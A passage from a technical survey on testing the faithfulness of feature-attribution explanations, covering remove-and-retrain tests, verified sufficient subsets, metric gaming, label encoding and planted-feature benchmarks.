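So attention rollout found words that help support the prediction but not words that the prediction depends on. Jantsch and colleagues also report a total, recovery minus disruption, of 7.1 for attention rollout and 1.5 for the random ranking. A reader who saw only the total would miss that all of this advantage comes from recovery.

Someone choosing a faithfulness metric has enough options to find one that makes a given method look good. The popular software library Quantus offers nine, according to Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They used two of the nine to compare LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out removal on 32 datasets. One of the two was designed for pixels, so they had to reformat each table row as an image. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset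 and the distribution of its features, so a good score on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these criteria require running the model on altered inputs. A photograph of a bird with a grey hole where the bird was, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output for the photograph falls, the cause may be the missing bird or the hole itself. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises this objection to its own deletion and insertion results.

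Suppose that in the training data for the two-feature model, x₂ equals 1 whenever x₁ does. The models 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and 5x₁ then give the same output for every training example, so nothing in the training data favors either one. They differ only at (1, 0), which never occurs in training. Removing x₂ from (1, 1) produces that input, so the leave-one-out score of x₂ is 2 for the first model and 0 for the second. Both scores correctly describe their functions, but the score of 2 results from an accident of training, and a developer would be mistaken to take it as a sign that the model had learned something about x₂.

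How much it matters that an altered input is unrealistic depends on the claim. If a hacker or a faulty sensor could produce that input, the model's response to it matters. If the reader wants to understand how the model handles ordinary cases, that response may be irrelevant. The conditional version of Shapley values keeps altered inputs realistic by filling each gap with values that fit the remaining features. But this can attribute importance to features the model doesn't use, and, as Sarpong and Commey point out, it requires estimating averages over many features at once.

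#### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to train the network on incomplete images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the missing pixels must have carried useful information, since the new network was trained on images with pixels removed. The tester then repeats the process with more pixels removed. The original experiments involved training five networks for each method at each level of removal, so the test takes a lot of computation.

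The test behaved as intended on artificial data. When a ranking placed the informative features last, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining, so it tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose a credit record contains the same late payment in two columns and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution assigns all of the late payment's importance to that column. After the column is removed, the retrained model learns to use the second one and is just as accurate as before, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy has been removed, a limitation acknowledged in the 2018 paper. In effect, ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed features add to the remaining ones. This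 is more useful to a scientist studying the data than to a developer debugging a particular model.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole. Accuracy may then stay high because the removed pixels match the bird so closely.

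ROAR also favours smooth attributions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that, on small photographs, removing the 70% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients and two other methods caused no drop in accuracy, while GradCAM's coarse maps did much better on the test. The researchers suspected that smoothness explained GradCAM's small lead over their own method, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps.

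Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied this effect more generally. They changed attribution maps using operations that had no access to the model or the data. The data processing inequality implies that such operations can't add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier maps tended to score better across three image datasets, and the same happened with ROAD, a variant of the test. A likely reason, which Yeh and colleagues also gave for removing squares, is that a network can recover scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a solid patch. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't by itself show that a method reveals more about the model.

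#### Training on masked inputs

While training a model, a developer can hide random subsets of features so that the model learns to handle incomplete inputs. Removal tests can then use the deployed model itself instead of a separate network. This doesn't help with models that are already trained, and it may reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

Training with missing features also changes what the tests measure. A classifier that handles missing features well will estimate the probability of each label from the features that remain. If one copy of the late payment is hidden, it will use the other, so leave-one-out scores will be close to zero for both columns even though the late payment matters a great deal. The training also protects only against gaps like those it included. A model trained on randomly scattered gaps may still respond oddly to one large, bird-shaped gap.

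#### Controlling how many words remain

Retraining a language model after every removal is rarely practical, so some researchers use gentler alterations instead. One such test, from Zhao and Shan, keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1. The tester measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word move from those for the full text. If D is that distance and D₀ is the distance when every word is blank, the result is (D₀ − D)/D₀, or zero if that is negative. A higher result means the retained words did more to preserve the prediction. A companion test removes each word with a probability equal to its score, and its result is D/D₀.

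Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this procedure. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the prediction is better preserved regardless of which words the method favours. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the retention test. Six of the seven established or simple methods in the table kept between 8 and 21 words and got at most 0.089.

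 The only method ahead of random scores was the researchers' own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and got 0.138.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, the scores 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Their square roots are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The words stay in the same order when ranked by score, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, on five datasets and two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

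With the correction, random scores fell to last place on the retention test for both models. On the removal test, at least two of the established methods had a lower average than random scores on each model. Grad-ELLM came first on removal for both models but only seventh of nine on retention. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above one half, which is a concern for anyone who reads just the few highlighted words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task. They also acknowledge that partly blanked text may still differ from the text the model was trained on.

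### Proving that a subset is enough

A rationale can pass a sufficiency test at one baseline and fail for other values of the missing features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use a stricter definition. A subset S is sufficient if

the model predicts the same label for x′ as for x, for every allowed input x′ that agrees with x on S

Nobody can try every such input, so researchers use a neural-network verifier, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a region. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a small network has three inputs with the values 0, 1 and 1. The verifier fixes the second and third and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could have. The predicted label's score must lie between 46 and 55, and the other label's between 15 and 22. These ranges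 don't overlap, so the second and third features are enough to guarantee the prediction.

#### The allowed region

The guarantee depends on how much the other features can change. Suppose the two-feature model approves an application when 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ is at least 2.5, and each free feature can vary by up to ε from its value of 1.

| ε | Smallest sufficient subset | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None of the features | The output can't fall below 4.32 |
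| 1 | x₁ | With x₁ fixed, the output can't fall below 3 |
| 2 | x₁ and x₂ | With only x₁ fixed, the output can fall to 1 |

All three answers are correct for the same model and input. A small region can make an important feature look unnecessary, while a large one may include impossible inputs and require extra features in the subset to account for them. Proving an explanation correct therefore doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

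In practice the regions are often small. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) lets the colour values in small photographs change by 8/255 or 16/255, about 3% or 6% of the full range. A subset that is sufficient for changes this small may not pass the ordinary sufficiency test, which blanks out the rest of the picture.

#### Minimal subsets

Selecting every feature always satisfies the definition, because no feature is left to change, so researchers also require the subset to be minimal in one of two senses. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if removing any one of its features would break the guarantee, and cardinally minimal if no other sufficient subset has fewer features.

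The usual algorithm finds a subset-minimal answer. It starts with all the features fixed and goes through them one by one, freeing each if the verifier can prove that the features still fixed are sufficient. The result can depend on the order. Suppose a hiring model accepts anyone who is male or who has both a degree and experience, and an applicant meets all three conditions. If the algorithm tries to free sex first, it ends with {degree, experience}. If it frees the degree first and then experience, it ends with {sex}. Both subsets are sufficient and subset-minimal, but only {sex} would alert a regulator. The proof for {degree, experience} establishes that changing this applicant's sex would not change the decision, but not that the model ignores sex, which decides the outcome for applicants without a degree.

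Requiring the smallest subset would expose the problem here. It wouldn't if a degree alone were enough, because {degree} and {sex} would then be the same size.

#### The cost of proof

Verifying one subset is NP-complete for common networks, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The one-by-one algorithm needs a verification for every feature. These verifications differ only in which features are fixed (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026), so a verifier can reuse earlier work. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network with known error bounds. Any subset sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they split some of the merged units and try again. This reduced the average time for a handwritten digit from 208 to 122 seconds, and for a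 traffic sign from about 6.5 hours to under 3.

Verifiers need time limits, which can leave unnecessary features in the explanation. When the verifier runs out of time, the usual algorithm keeps the feature, just as it would if the verifier had found a change that alters the prediction. De Palma and colleagues tested this on image networks with up to 230,000 ReLU units, which is large for verification but much smaller than a current language model. The standard explanations took between 45 minutes and 7 hours per image. For handwritten digits, they contained on average 248 of the 784 pixels with one network and 452 with a larger one. The algorithm kept all of these pixels because the verifier ran out of time, not because it had shown any of them to be necessary.

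De Palma and colleagues therefore report the two cases separately. They label a pixel counterfactual if the verifier finds an alteration that changes the prediction once that pixel is free to vary, and unknown if the verifier reaches its time limit. Later searches may also alter the unknown pixels, which makes prediction-changing alterations easier to find. With the larger network, this gave an average of 207 counterfactual and 249 unknown pixels per digit and took about a third of the time. The total is no smaller, but a reader can now tell which pixels the verifier has shown to matter. The averages come from only three images for the larger network and ten for the smaller one.

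Finding the smallest subset is harder still, and in the worst case takes exponentially many verifications. But for networks that add up separate functions of each feature, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds the smallest subset with a number of verifications that grows only in proportion to the number of features. Because features in these networks don't interact, the most that one feature can lower the score doesn't depend on the others. An algorithm can therefore free features one by one, starting with those that can lower the score least, and stop before their combined effect could change the decision.

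This method fails if the model contains a term such as 2x₁x₂, because the harm from freeing x₁ then depends on whether x₂ is free. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. It becomes manageable again if the interacting features form small separate groups, since one can then treat each group as a unit. With models built this way, their method found smaller subsets than the one-by-one algorithm on all nine tabular datasets. The average subset contained 21% of the features instead of 55% for home-equity credit applications, but 16% instead of 17% for Californian house prices. Some of the larger gaps may be due to time limits, since the one-by-one searches on the credit data took 50 minutes on average.

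Faster methods look for sufficient subsets by sampling altered inputs. Bassan and colleagues checked two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. At best, 25% of the subsets were strictly sufficient, and for small colour photographs the figures were 3% and 0%. This comparison is a little unfair, because both methods aim only for nearly sufficient subsets, and Anchors took about a second per image or less. A subset that preserves the prediction for 99% of realistic inputs would fail the strict test but could still be good enough for a developer looking for bugs, though not for someone who has to rule out a rare failure, which could be among the remaining 1%.

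## Ruling out methods that pass without explaining

A good result on a removal test is evidence for an explanation only if a useless explanation would be unlikely to produce it. A developer can get a good result by searching for the feature ranking that scores best, by changing how the model responds to incomplete inputs, or by using a method whose choice of features reveals the label. Whether the search counts as cheating depends on what the developer wanted the test to measure.

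### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that criteria like comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the input, the explanation and the model. A developer has all three, so nothing prevents them from looking for the explanation that the criterion rates highest. If higher values of a criterion m are better, an explanation e* "solves" m for an input x when

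m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e

Some familiar methods already do this. Leave-one-out removal scores each feature by the effect of removing it, so its scores correlate perfectly with the effects of removing single features. Sarpong and Commey note that a method satisfying completeness likewise passes any test of whether its scores add up to the right total.

Zhou and Shah searched for the word ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every number of top words from none to all. The two-feature model 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ has only two rankings, which score 1 with x₁ first and −1 with x₂ first. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their film-review data, has about 10¹⁷ rankings, so they used beam search. The algorithm tries each word in first place and keeps the 100 best beginnings. It then extends each of these with every remaining word and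 keeps the best 100 again, repeating this step until all the words are ranked.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Label changes after removing the top word (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 23.0% |
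| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 72.3% | 3.4% |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.4 seconds per sentence. When it kept only the best beginning at each step, it took 0.4 seconds and still reached 0.697.

One objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this. The search did well on the two criteria it did not optimise (the last two columns of the table). They also added random noise to the rankings, reasoning that a search that had exploited accidents of particular word combinations would do badly once a few words changed places. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but stayed the highest. When they planted words that determined the label, the search found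 them at least as precisely as any other method in three of six settings. They conclude that anyone who accepts a criterion as a measure of quality should use it to define the explanation, instead of inventing a method and hoping it scores well.

These experiments covered one classifier and one dataset. The other criteria also involved deleting words, so if the classifier responded oddly to incomplete sentences, that could have helped the search on all of them. The search also produces only a ranking, not scores.

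Optimising a criterion is legitimate when the criterion is the specification, as when a reader wants the shortest passage that preserves a classifier's label and the method searches for that passage. It is a fault when the criterion is a proxy for something else, such as which words the model relies on in ordinary sentences, because the search can improve the score without finding those words. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, similarly propose that serious efforts to raise a benchmark score should bring about the improvement people wanted. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in computer vision.

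A method that does badly on another criterion hasn't necessarily overfitted, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that criteria can disagree because they measure different things. A fairer check is to keep the same claim and change a detail of the test, such as what replaces the missing words.

### A better score for the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving any explanation. The comprehensiveness test removes the highlighted words from a text, and the sufficiency test removes everything else. The resulting texts look so unlike ordinary ones that software can learn to recognise them and tell which test they come from. Hsia and colleagues added a component that did this and, for each incomplete text, returned whatever confidence would give the best score. Complete reviews still went to the original model, so its predictions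 and the highlights stayed the same.

On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of highlights based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so higher is better and the maximum is 1.

| Highlighted words | Original model | Altered system |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
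| Random | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlights in the altered system scored more than twice as high as LIME's highlights with the original model. Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness. Each explanation covered a tenth of the words, and the original model was still 78% confident on average after those words were removed, so the altered system could score much higher by outputting a confidence near zero.

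The measurements are correct, because the altered system loses confidence when the highlighted words are missing. But it treats complete reviews exactly as before, so a reader learns nothing new about them from the higher score.

How much this matters depends on who controls the model. On a leaderboard that ranks models and explanations together, a competitor can decide how the model responds to the test inputs. This matters much less to an auditor comparing LIME with SHAP on a model that someone else trained for ordinary use. But even when nobody is gaming the test, two models can give the same outputs on complete texts and different outputs when parts of the text are missing, so a difference in score between models may have little to do with their explanations.

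### Giving away the label

Some systems build the explanation into the prediction. A selector chooses a few features, and a predictor outputs the label from those features alone. This does not guarantee a faithful rationale. When a developer trains the two parts together, the selector can learn to convey the label through which features it chooses rather than through what they contain, which is called encoding. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, the selector marks a full stop in every review it judges positive and a comma in every review it judges negative. The predictor can recover the label perfectly from the punctuation mark, but a reader learns nothing about the review.

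Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that training can favour such codes. Their proof covers cases where the features determine the label without error and there are at least as many features as labels. If training rewards accuracy and penalises every selected feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector does all the classifying, then picks the feature that stands for the label. When they limited the L2X method to one pixel out of 784, it still identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy.

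Their remedy is EVAL-X, a separate evaluator model trained to predict the label from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the input. During training, the positions of the hidden features carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from them. A network retrained on a method's own selections, as in ROAR, can learn to do this. Given the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, accuracy fell from 75% with L2X's own predictor to 54% with EVAL-X.

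Hsia and colleagues then found simple encoders that pass this test. One highlights the words in a review that are most typical of training reviews with the model's predicted label. It uses nothing else about how the model handled the review. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, against 92.5% for the original classifier, which is within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed. With one word, its accuracy was only 61.5%, so the encoder would have failed the test. But anyone with access to the evaluator can pass with one word by trying the words one at a time until the evaluator outputs the required label.

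These encoders pass because the evaluator checks whether the highlighted words suggest the label, not whether the method left out words that suggest the opposite. In a review containing both "superb" and "dull", such an encoder can highlight only "superb" if the model predicts a positive label and only "dull" if it predicts a negative one, and pass either way.

Encoding also occurs without a trained selector. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) trained networks on every possible input to small logical formulas and found that standard attribution methods can convey the label through the order of their scores.

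#### Explanations made with the true label

Most attribution methods explain one label at a time, so someone has to choose the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that choosing the true label can leak it through the features the explanation keeps. For example, if two medical tests disagree for a group of patients, half of whom have the disease, an explanation of the true label will keep the positive test for patients who are ill and the negative test for those who are well. An evaluator given only the kept test can diagnose every patient correctly, although nobody who saw both tests could do better than chance.

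One study proved that if a method selects features using only the input, the subset it selects cannot, on average, predict the label better than the full input. A subset that does better is therefore a warning sign that the method has leaked the label through its choice of features. The study tested seven common methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge notes. When the methods explained the true label, many of them produced subsets that predicted it better than the full input did. Errors in the model that scored the subsets could also cause this, so the study included two versions of SHAP that provably don't leak the label on average. Their subsets sometimes beat the full input too, but by less, which suggests that leakage caused most of the excess.

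Explaining the predicted label avoids this problem but can still make a prediction look too certain. If a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, highlights for that label may omit the reassuring parts of the notes, which a doctor starting a shift might need. The two versions of SHAP instead score features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all the labels. Methods of this kind did better on average than the common ones on two of the three datasets, but worse on the discharge notes.

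#### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers the known cases of encoding by selection. An explanation method encodes if, for some selections S that occur with positive probability,

P(label | values in S, and the method selected S) ≠ P(label | values in S)

In other words, knowing that the method chose these features says something about the label that the features' values do not.

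One of their examples has three features, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. When c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation method shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should expect the label 1 with probability (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, since c could be either value. Someone who also knows that the method chose a can infer that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. Because the two probabilities differ, the method encodes.

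Medical data can have the same structure. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient with chest pain. An explanation that highlights the scan but not the troponin result leaves out why the scan mattered.

ROAR gives the encoding method in this example the best possible result, because once it removes the chosen feature, nothing left predicts the label. EVAL-X does somewhat better. Puli and colleagues proved that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But that explanation may be longer than the developer allows, and among shorter ones an encoder can come first. They therefore subtract a penalty:

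STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the selection adds about the label)

EVAL-X here is the average logarithm of the probability that the selected values give to the true label. The penalty term is the mutual information between the label and the fact that the method chose S, given the values in S. It equals zero only for methods that don't encode. The results for the three-feature example, with natural logarithms and α = 20, are:

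| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Information added by the selection | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| a and c if c = 1, otherwise b and c | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

If the developer allows only one feature, EVAL-X favours the encoder in the third row, but the penalty moves it to last place. With two equally likely labels, an explanation without encoding cannot score below −0.69 on STRIPE-X, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

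Puli and colleagues used this test on REAL-X, which the inventors of EVAL-X had designed to prevent encoding by training the predictor on inputs with randomly hidden features. In an image task, a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and REAL-X could select only one patch. It always selected the relevant animal and left out the colour, which is encoding. Training the predictor separately therefore isn't enough if the explanation can't include every feature that matters.

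They also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ended with either an instruction to swap the adjectives or a sentence that left them unchanged. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its answer on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the final sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied to the film. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78. A developer who trusted the selected words would conclude that only the adjectives mattered.

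#### Switch features

A trained selector can easily leave out features like c and troponin. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies a general class of such features, called switch features, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. In its example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above it. Temperature matters every day, but if the system replaces every unselected feature with zero, the predictor can learn that a temperature of zero means "warm". The selector then leaves temperature out on every warm day without losing accuracy.

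Ellinson and colleagues proved that this solution can score better on the usual training objective than the correct one. The selector can omit the switch feature for at least the share of inputs that fall in the feature's most common range, which is half if there are two equally likely ranges. In their tests on artificial data with such a feature, L2X selected it for about 58% of inputs and INVASE, another jointly trained method, for about 51%. REAL-X, which could select several features in these tests, selected it every time.

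Their own method also had a median of 100%. It trains both parts together but replaces unselected features with random draws from the data, so a replaced temperature looks like any other temperature. Even an ideal version, which draws the hidden values from their distribution given the selected values, can leak the label because the selector can choose features according to their values. Their claim that leakage becomes impossible in this version is therefore too strong. For example, if the input includes 100 random bits unrelated to the label, a selector that has worked out the label could show only the 1s when the label is positive and only the 0s when it is negative. After random draws replace the hidden bits, the predictor would see about 75 1s in the first case and about 25 in the second. The penalty on selected features discourages this encoding, which may be why the experiments found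 no leakage.

### Controls for an evaluator

An evaluator should freeze the model before comparing explanation methods, so that nobody can raise a score by changing how the model treats incomplete inputs. Every comparison should include random highlights. These scored 0.006 with Zhou and Shah's ordinary classifier, so the much higher scores of other methods were meaningful. If random highlights score well, as in the altered system of Hsia and colleagues, the result comes from the model's response to missing words. Someone could prepare a model for one test, so the evaluator should also vary how many words they remove and what they put in their place.

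Developers should state which criterion, if any, their method optimises. A search can then provide a reference point for the method's score, as when LIME's 0.649 is compared with the 0.720 that a search reached. Independent evidence requires information that the method did not have. Zhou and Shah compare this with ordinary accuracy tests, which work because the model has no access to the right answers. They recommend measuring whether explanations make a practical difference to their users, which would avoid the problem.

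To check for encoding, the evaluator should keep the true labels away from the explanation method and pass its selections to a model trained on randomly hidden features. The developer shouldn't have access to that model, or they could search for words that score well on it. Performance far below the original predictor's suggests encoding, and performance above that on the full input suggests leakage. If the explanation is meant to describe a model rather than the data, Puli and colleagues recommend drawing the labels from that model's predictions.

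Encoders like the one that highlights typical words can pass these comparisons, so the evaluator should also change some unselected features and run the method again. If the selection changes, those features influenced it without appearing in the explanation. If those features also carry information about the label that the selected values lack, the method is an encoder. In the reviews given to Llama 3, changing only the final sentence moved the highlight from one adjective to the other.

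STRIPE-X measures this dependence, but the evaluator has to estimate it with trained models, and a large α magnifies any error. Puli and colleagues chose α = 20 because it separated the encoding and non-encoding methods they already knew about. An explanation that always selects the same features cannot encode, so it can be used to check the estimate. If the estimated information for that explanation is well above zero, the estimate is too inaccurate to count against any other method.

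## Testing where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the features an ordinary trained model relies on, so the tests so far compare an explanation with indirect evidence, such as the effect of deleting words. A developer can instead train a model so that they know at least one feature it relies on. They add an artificial feature to the data, arrange the labels so that a model can't do well without it, and confirm that the trained model uses it. A good explanation of the model should then include that feature.

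### Planting a feature in images

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts from a realistic concern about X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a cancer centre. If the cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, a classifier may learn to rely on the timestamp, because most of the images that have one show cancer.

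Printing a timestamp on every positive image would not be enough for a test, since a model could still ignore it and diagnose cancer from the tissue. Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the link between the tissue and the labels. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the timestamp to the images whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the timestamp can't have an expected accuracy above

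p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the tissue carries no information about the new labels, so a model that is much more than 50% accurate must be using the timestamp. Luck is a plausible explanation only in small tests. Guessing would get at least 75% of the labels right in about 2% of tests with 20 images, but in fewer than one in ten billion tests with 200.

Skipping this step can make the answer key wrong. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues matched the backgrounds of dog and bird pictures to the labels, so that the background predicted the label. Their model was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. An attribution that highlighted the bird might therefore have been right.

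The answer key must also allow for cases where the absence of a feature is the evidence. A model can label an image negative because the corner has no timestamp, so a correct attribution may highlight an empty corner. Zhou and colleagues include in the key the whole area that the alteration could have affected, in images of both classes.

For their main experiment, they collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and set r to 0.5. They altered the photographs in one class by blurring, brightening, shifting the hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were more than 95% accurate. For these 70, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered area.

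None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put nearly all of its attribution inside the altered area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% inside areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when its presence was the evidence than when its absence was. The share inside the altered area should have risen as a network became more accurate during training, but it rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.

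Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which language models use to combine information from different words. Some researchers read these weights as attributions. The team gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

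Two systems that select a rationale before classifying did much better on the same reviews, choosing the articles almost perfectly. The researchers then made the articles in one half of each review uninformative. The systems still chose almost only articles, including some of the uninformative ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that those words had influenced the label.

### Planting words in texts

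In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a planted-word test for finding the shortcuts that text classifiers learn. They cite evidence that when a film review contains a phrase like "3 out of 10", classifiers based on the language model BERT largely ignore the rest of the review. A useful attribution would rank the words in that phrase first.

They invent tokens that don't occur in the original data, insert them into copies of real texts, and set the label of each copy by one of three rules:

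- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a second special token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

The copies make the dataset 20% larger. For two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone does not reliably predict the label.

Two checks confirm that a model has learned the rule, so that the right answer is known. A model trained on the mixed data should be almost perfectly accurate on new texts labelled by the rule, and a model of the same design trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. On all nine combinations of dataset and rule, the models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, and those trained only on the original data were 50% accurate. Learning the rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts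 by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

The score is precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. If the rule uses two tokens, for example, a method that ranks one first and the other tenth scores 0.5. The table gives results on short film reviews for two kinds of network, BERT and the older LSTM, which processes words in sequence.

| Method | Network | One token | Token needing a second | Two tokens in order |
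|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient (length) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the planted tokens in the LSTM when the rule used two tokens. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked far better for the LSTM than for BERT. On longer film reviews, however, this method's precision for the LSTM fell from 1.00 with one token to 0.35 when that token had an effect only alongside a second. Testing only the simplest rule would not have revealed this drop.

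Small choices in the calculation mattered just as much. A network represents each word by a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the developer has to turn into one score. For BERT with one token, precision was 0.99 when the score was the list's length as a vector, but about 0.4 when it was the average, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found planted words in only 12–13% of cases.

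These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little, but the difference between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Building the model by hand

A trained model may use a planted feature in ways that nobody intended. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty by using small networks with weights set by hand, so that each network computes a known formula. Each network isolates a single kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. The paper also tests trained networks for comparison.

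The table shows the mean squared error between several methods' attributions and the answer key for three handmade networks. Lower is better. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
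| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |

All four methods were correct for a weighted sum. On the other two tests, part of the error comes from the answer key. For example, the model 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ fits the last column if x₂ is a switch that raises the weight of x₁ from 3 to 5. Lee and colleagues calculate the key by turning on the switch first and then x₁, which gives (5, 0) at the input (1, 1). The correct Shapley values, (4, 1), would count as an error.

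When one feature raises the output by 4 and a second cancels the increase, the answer key adds them in that order and scores them (4, −4). Shapley values are (2, −2). Gradient-based methods can give (0, 0), because the cancellation switches off the part of the network that carried the signal. All three pairs sum to the correct total of 0, but the Shapley values at least show that the features conflict, whereas zeros would suggest that neither feature does anything.

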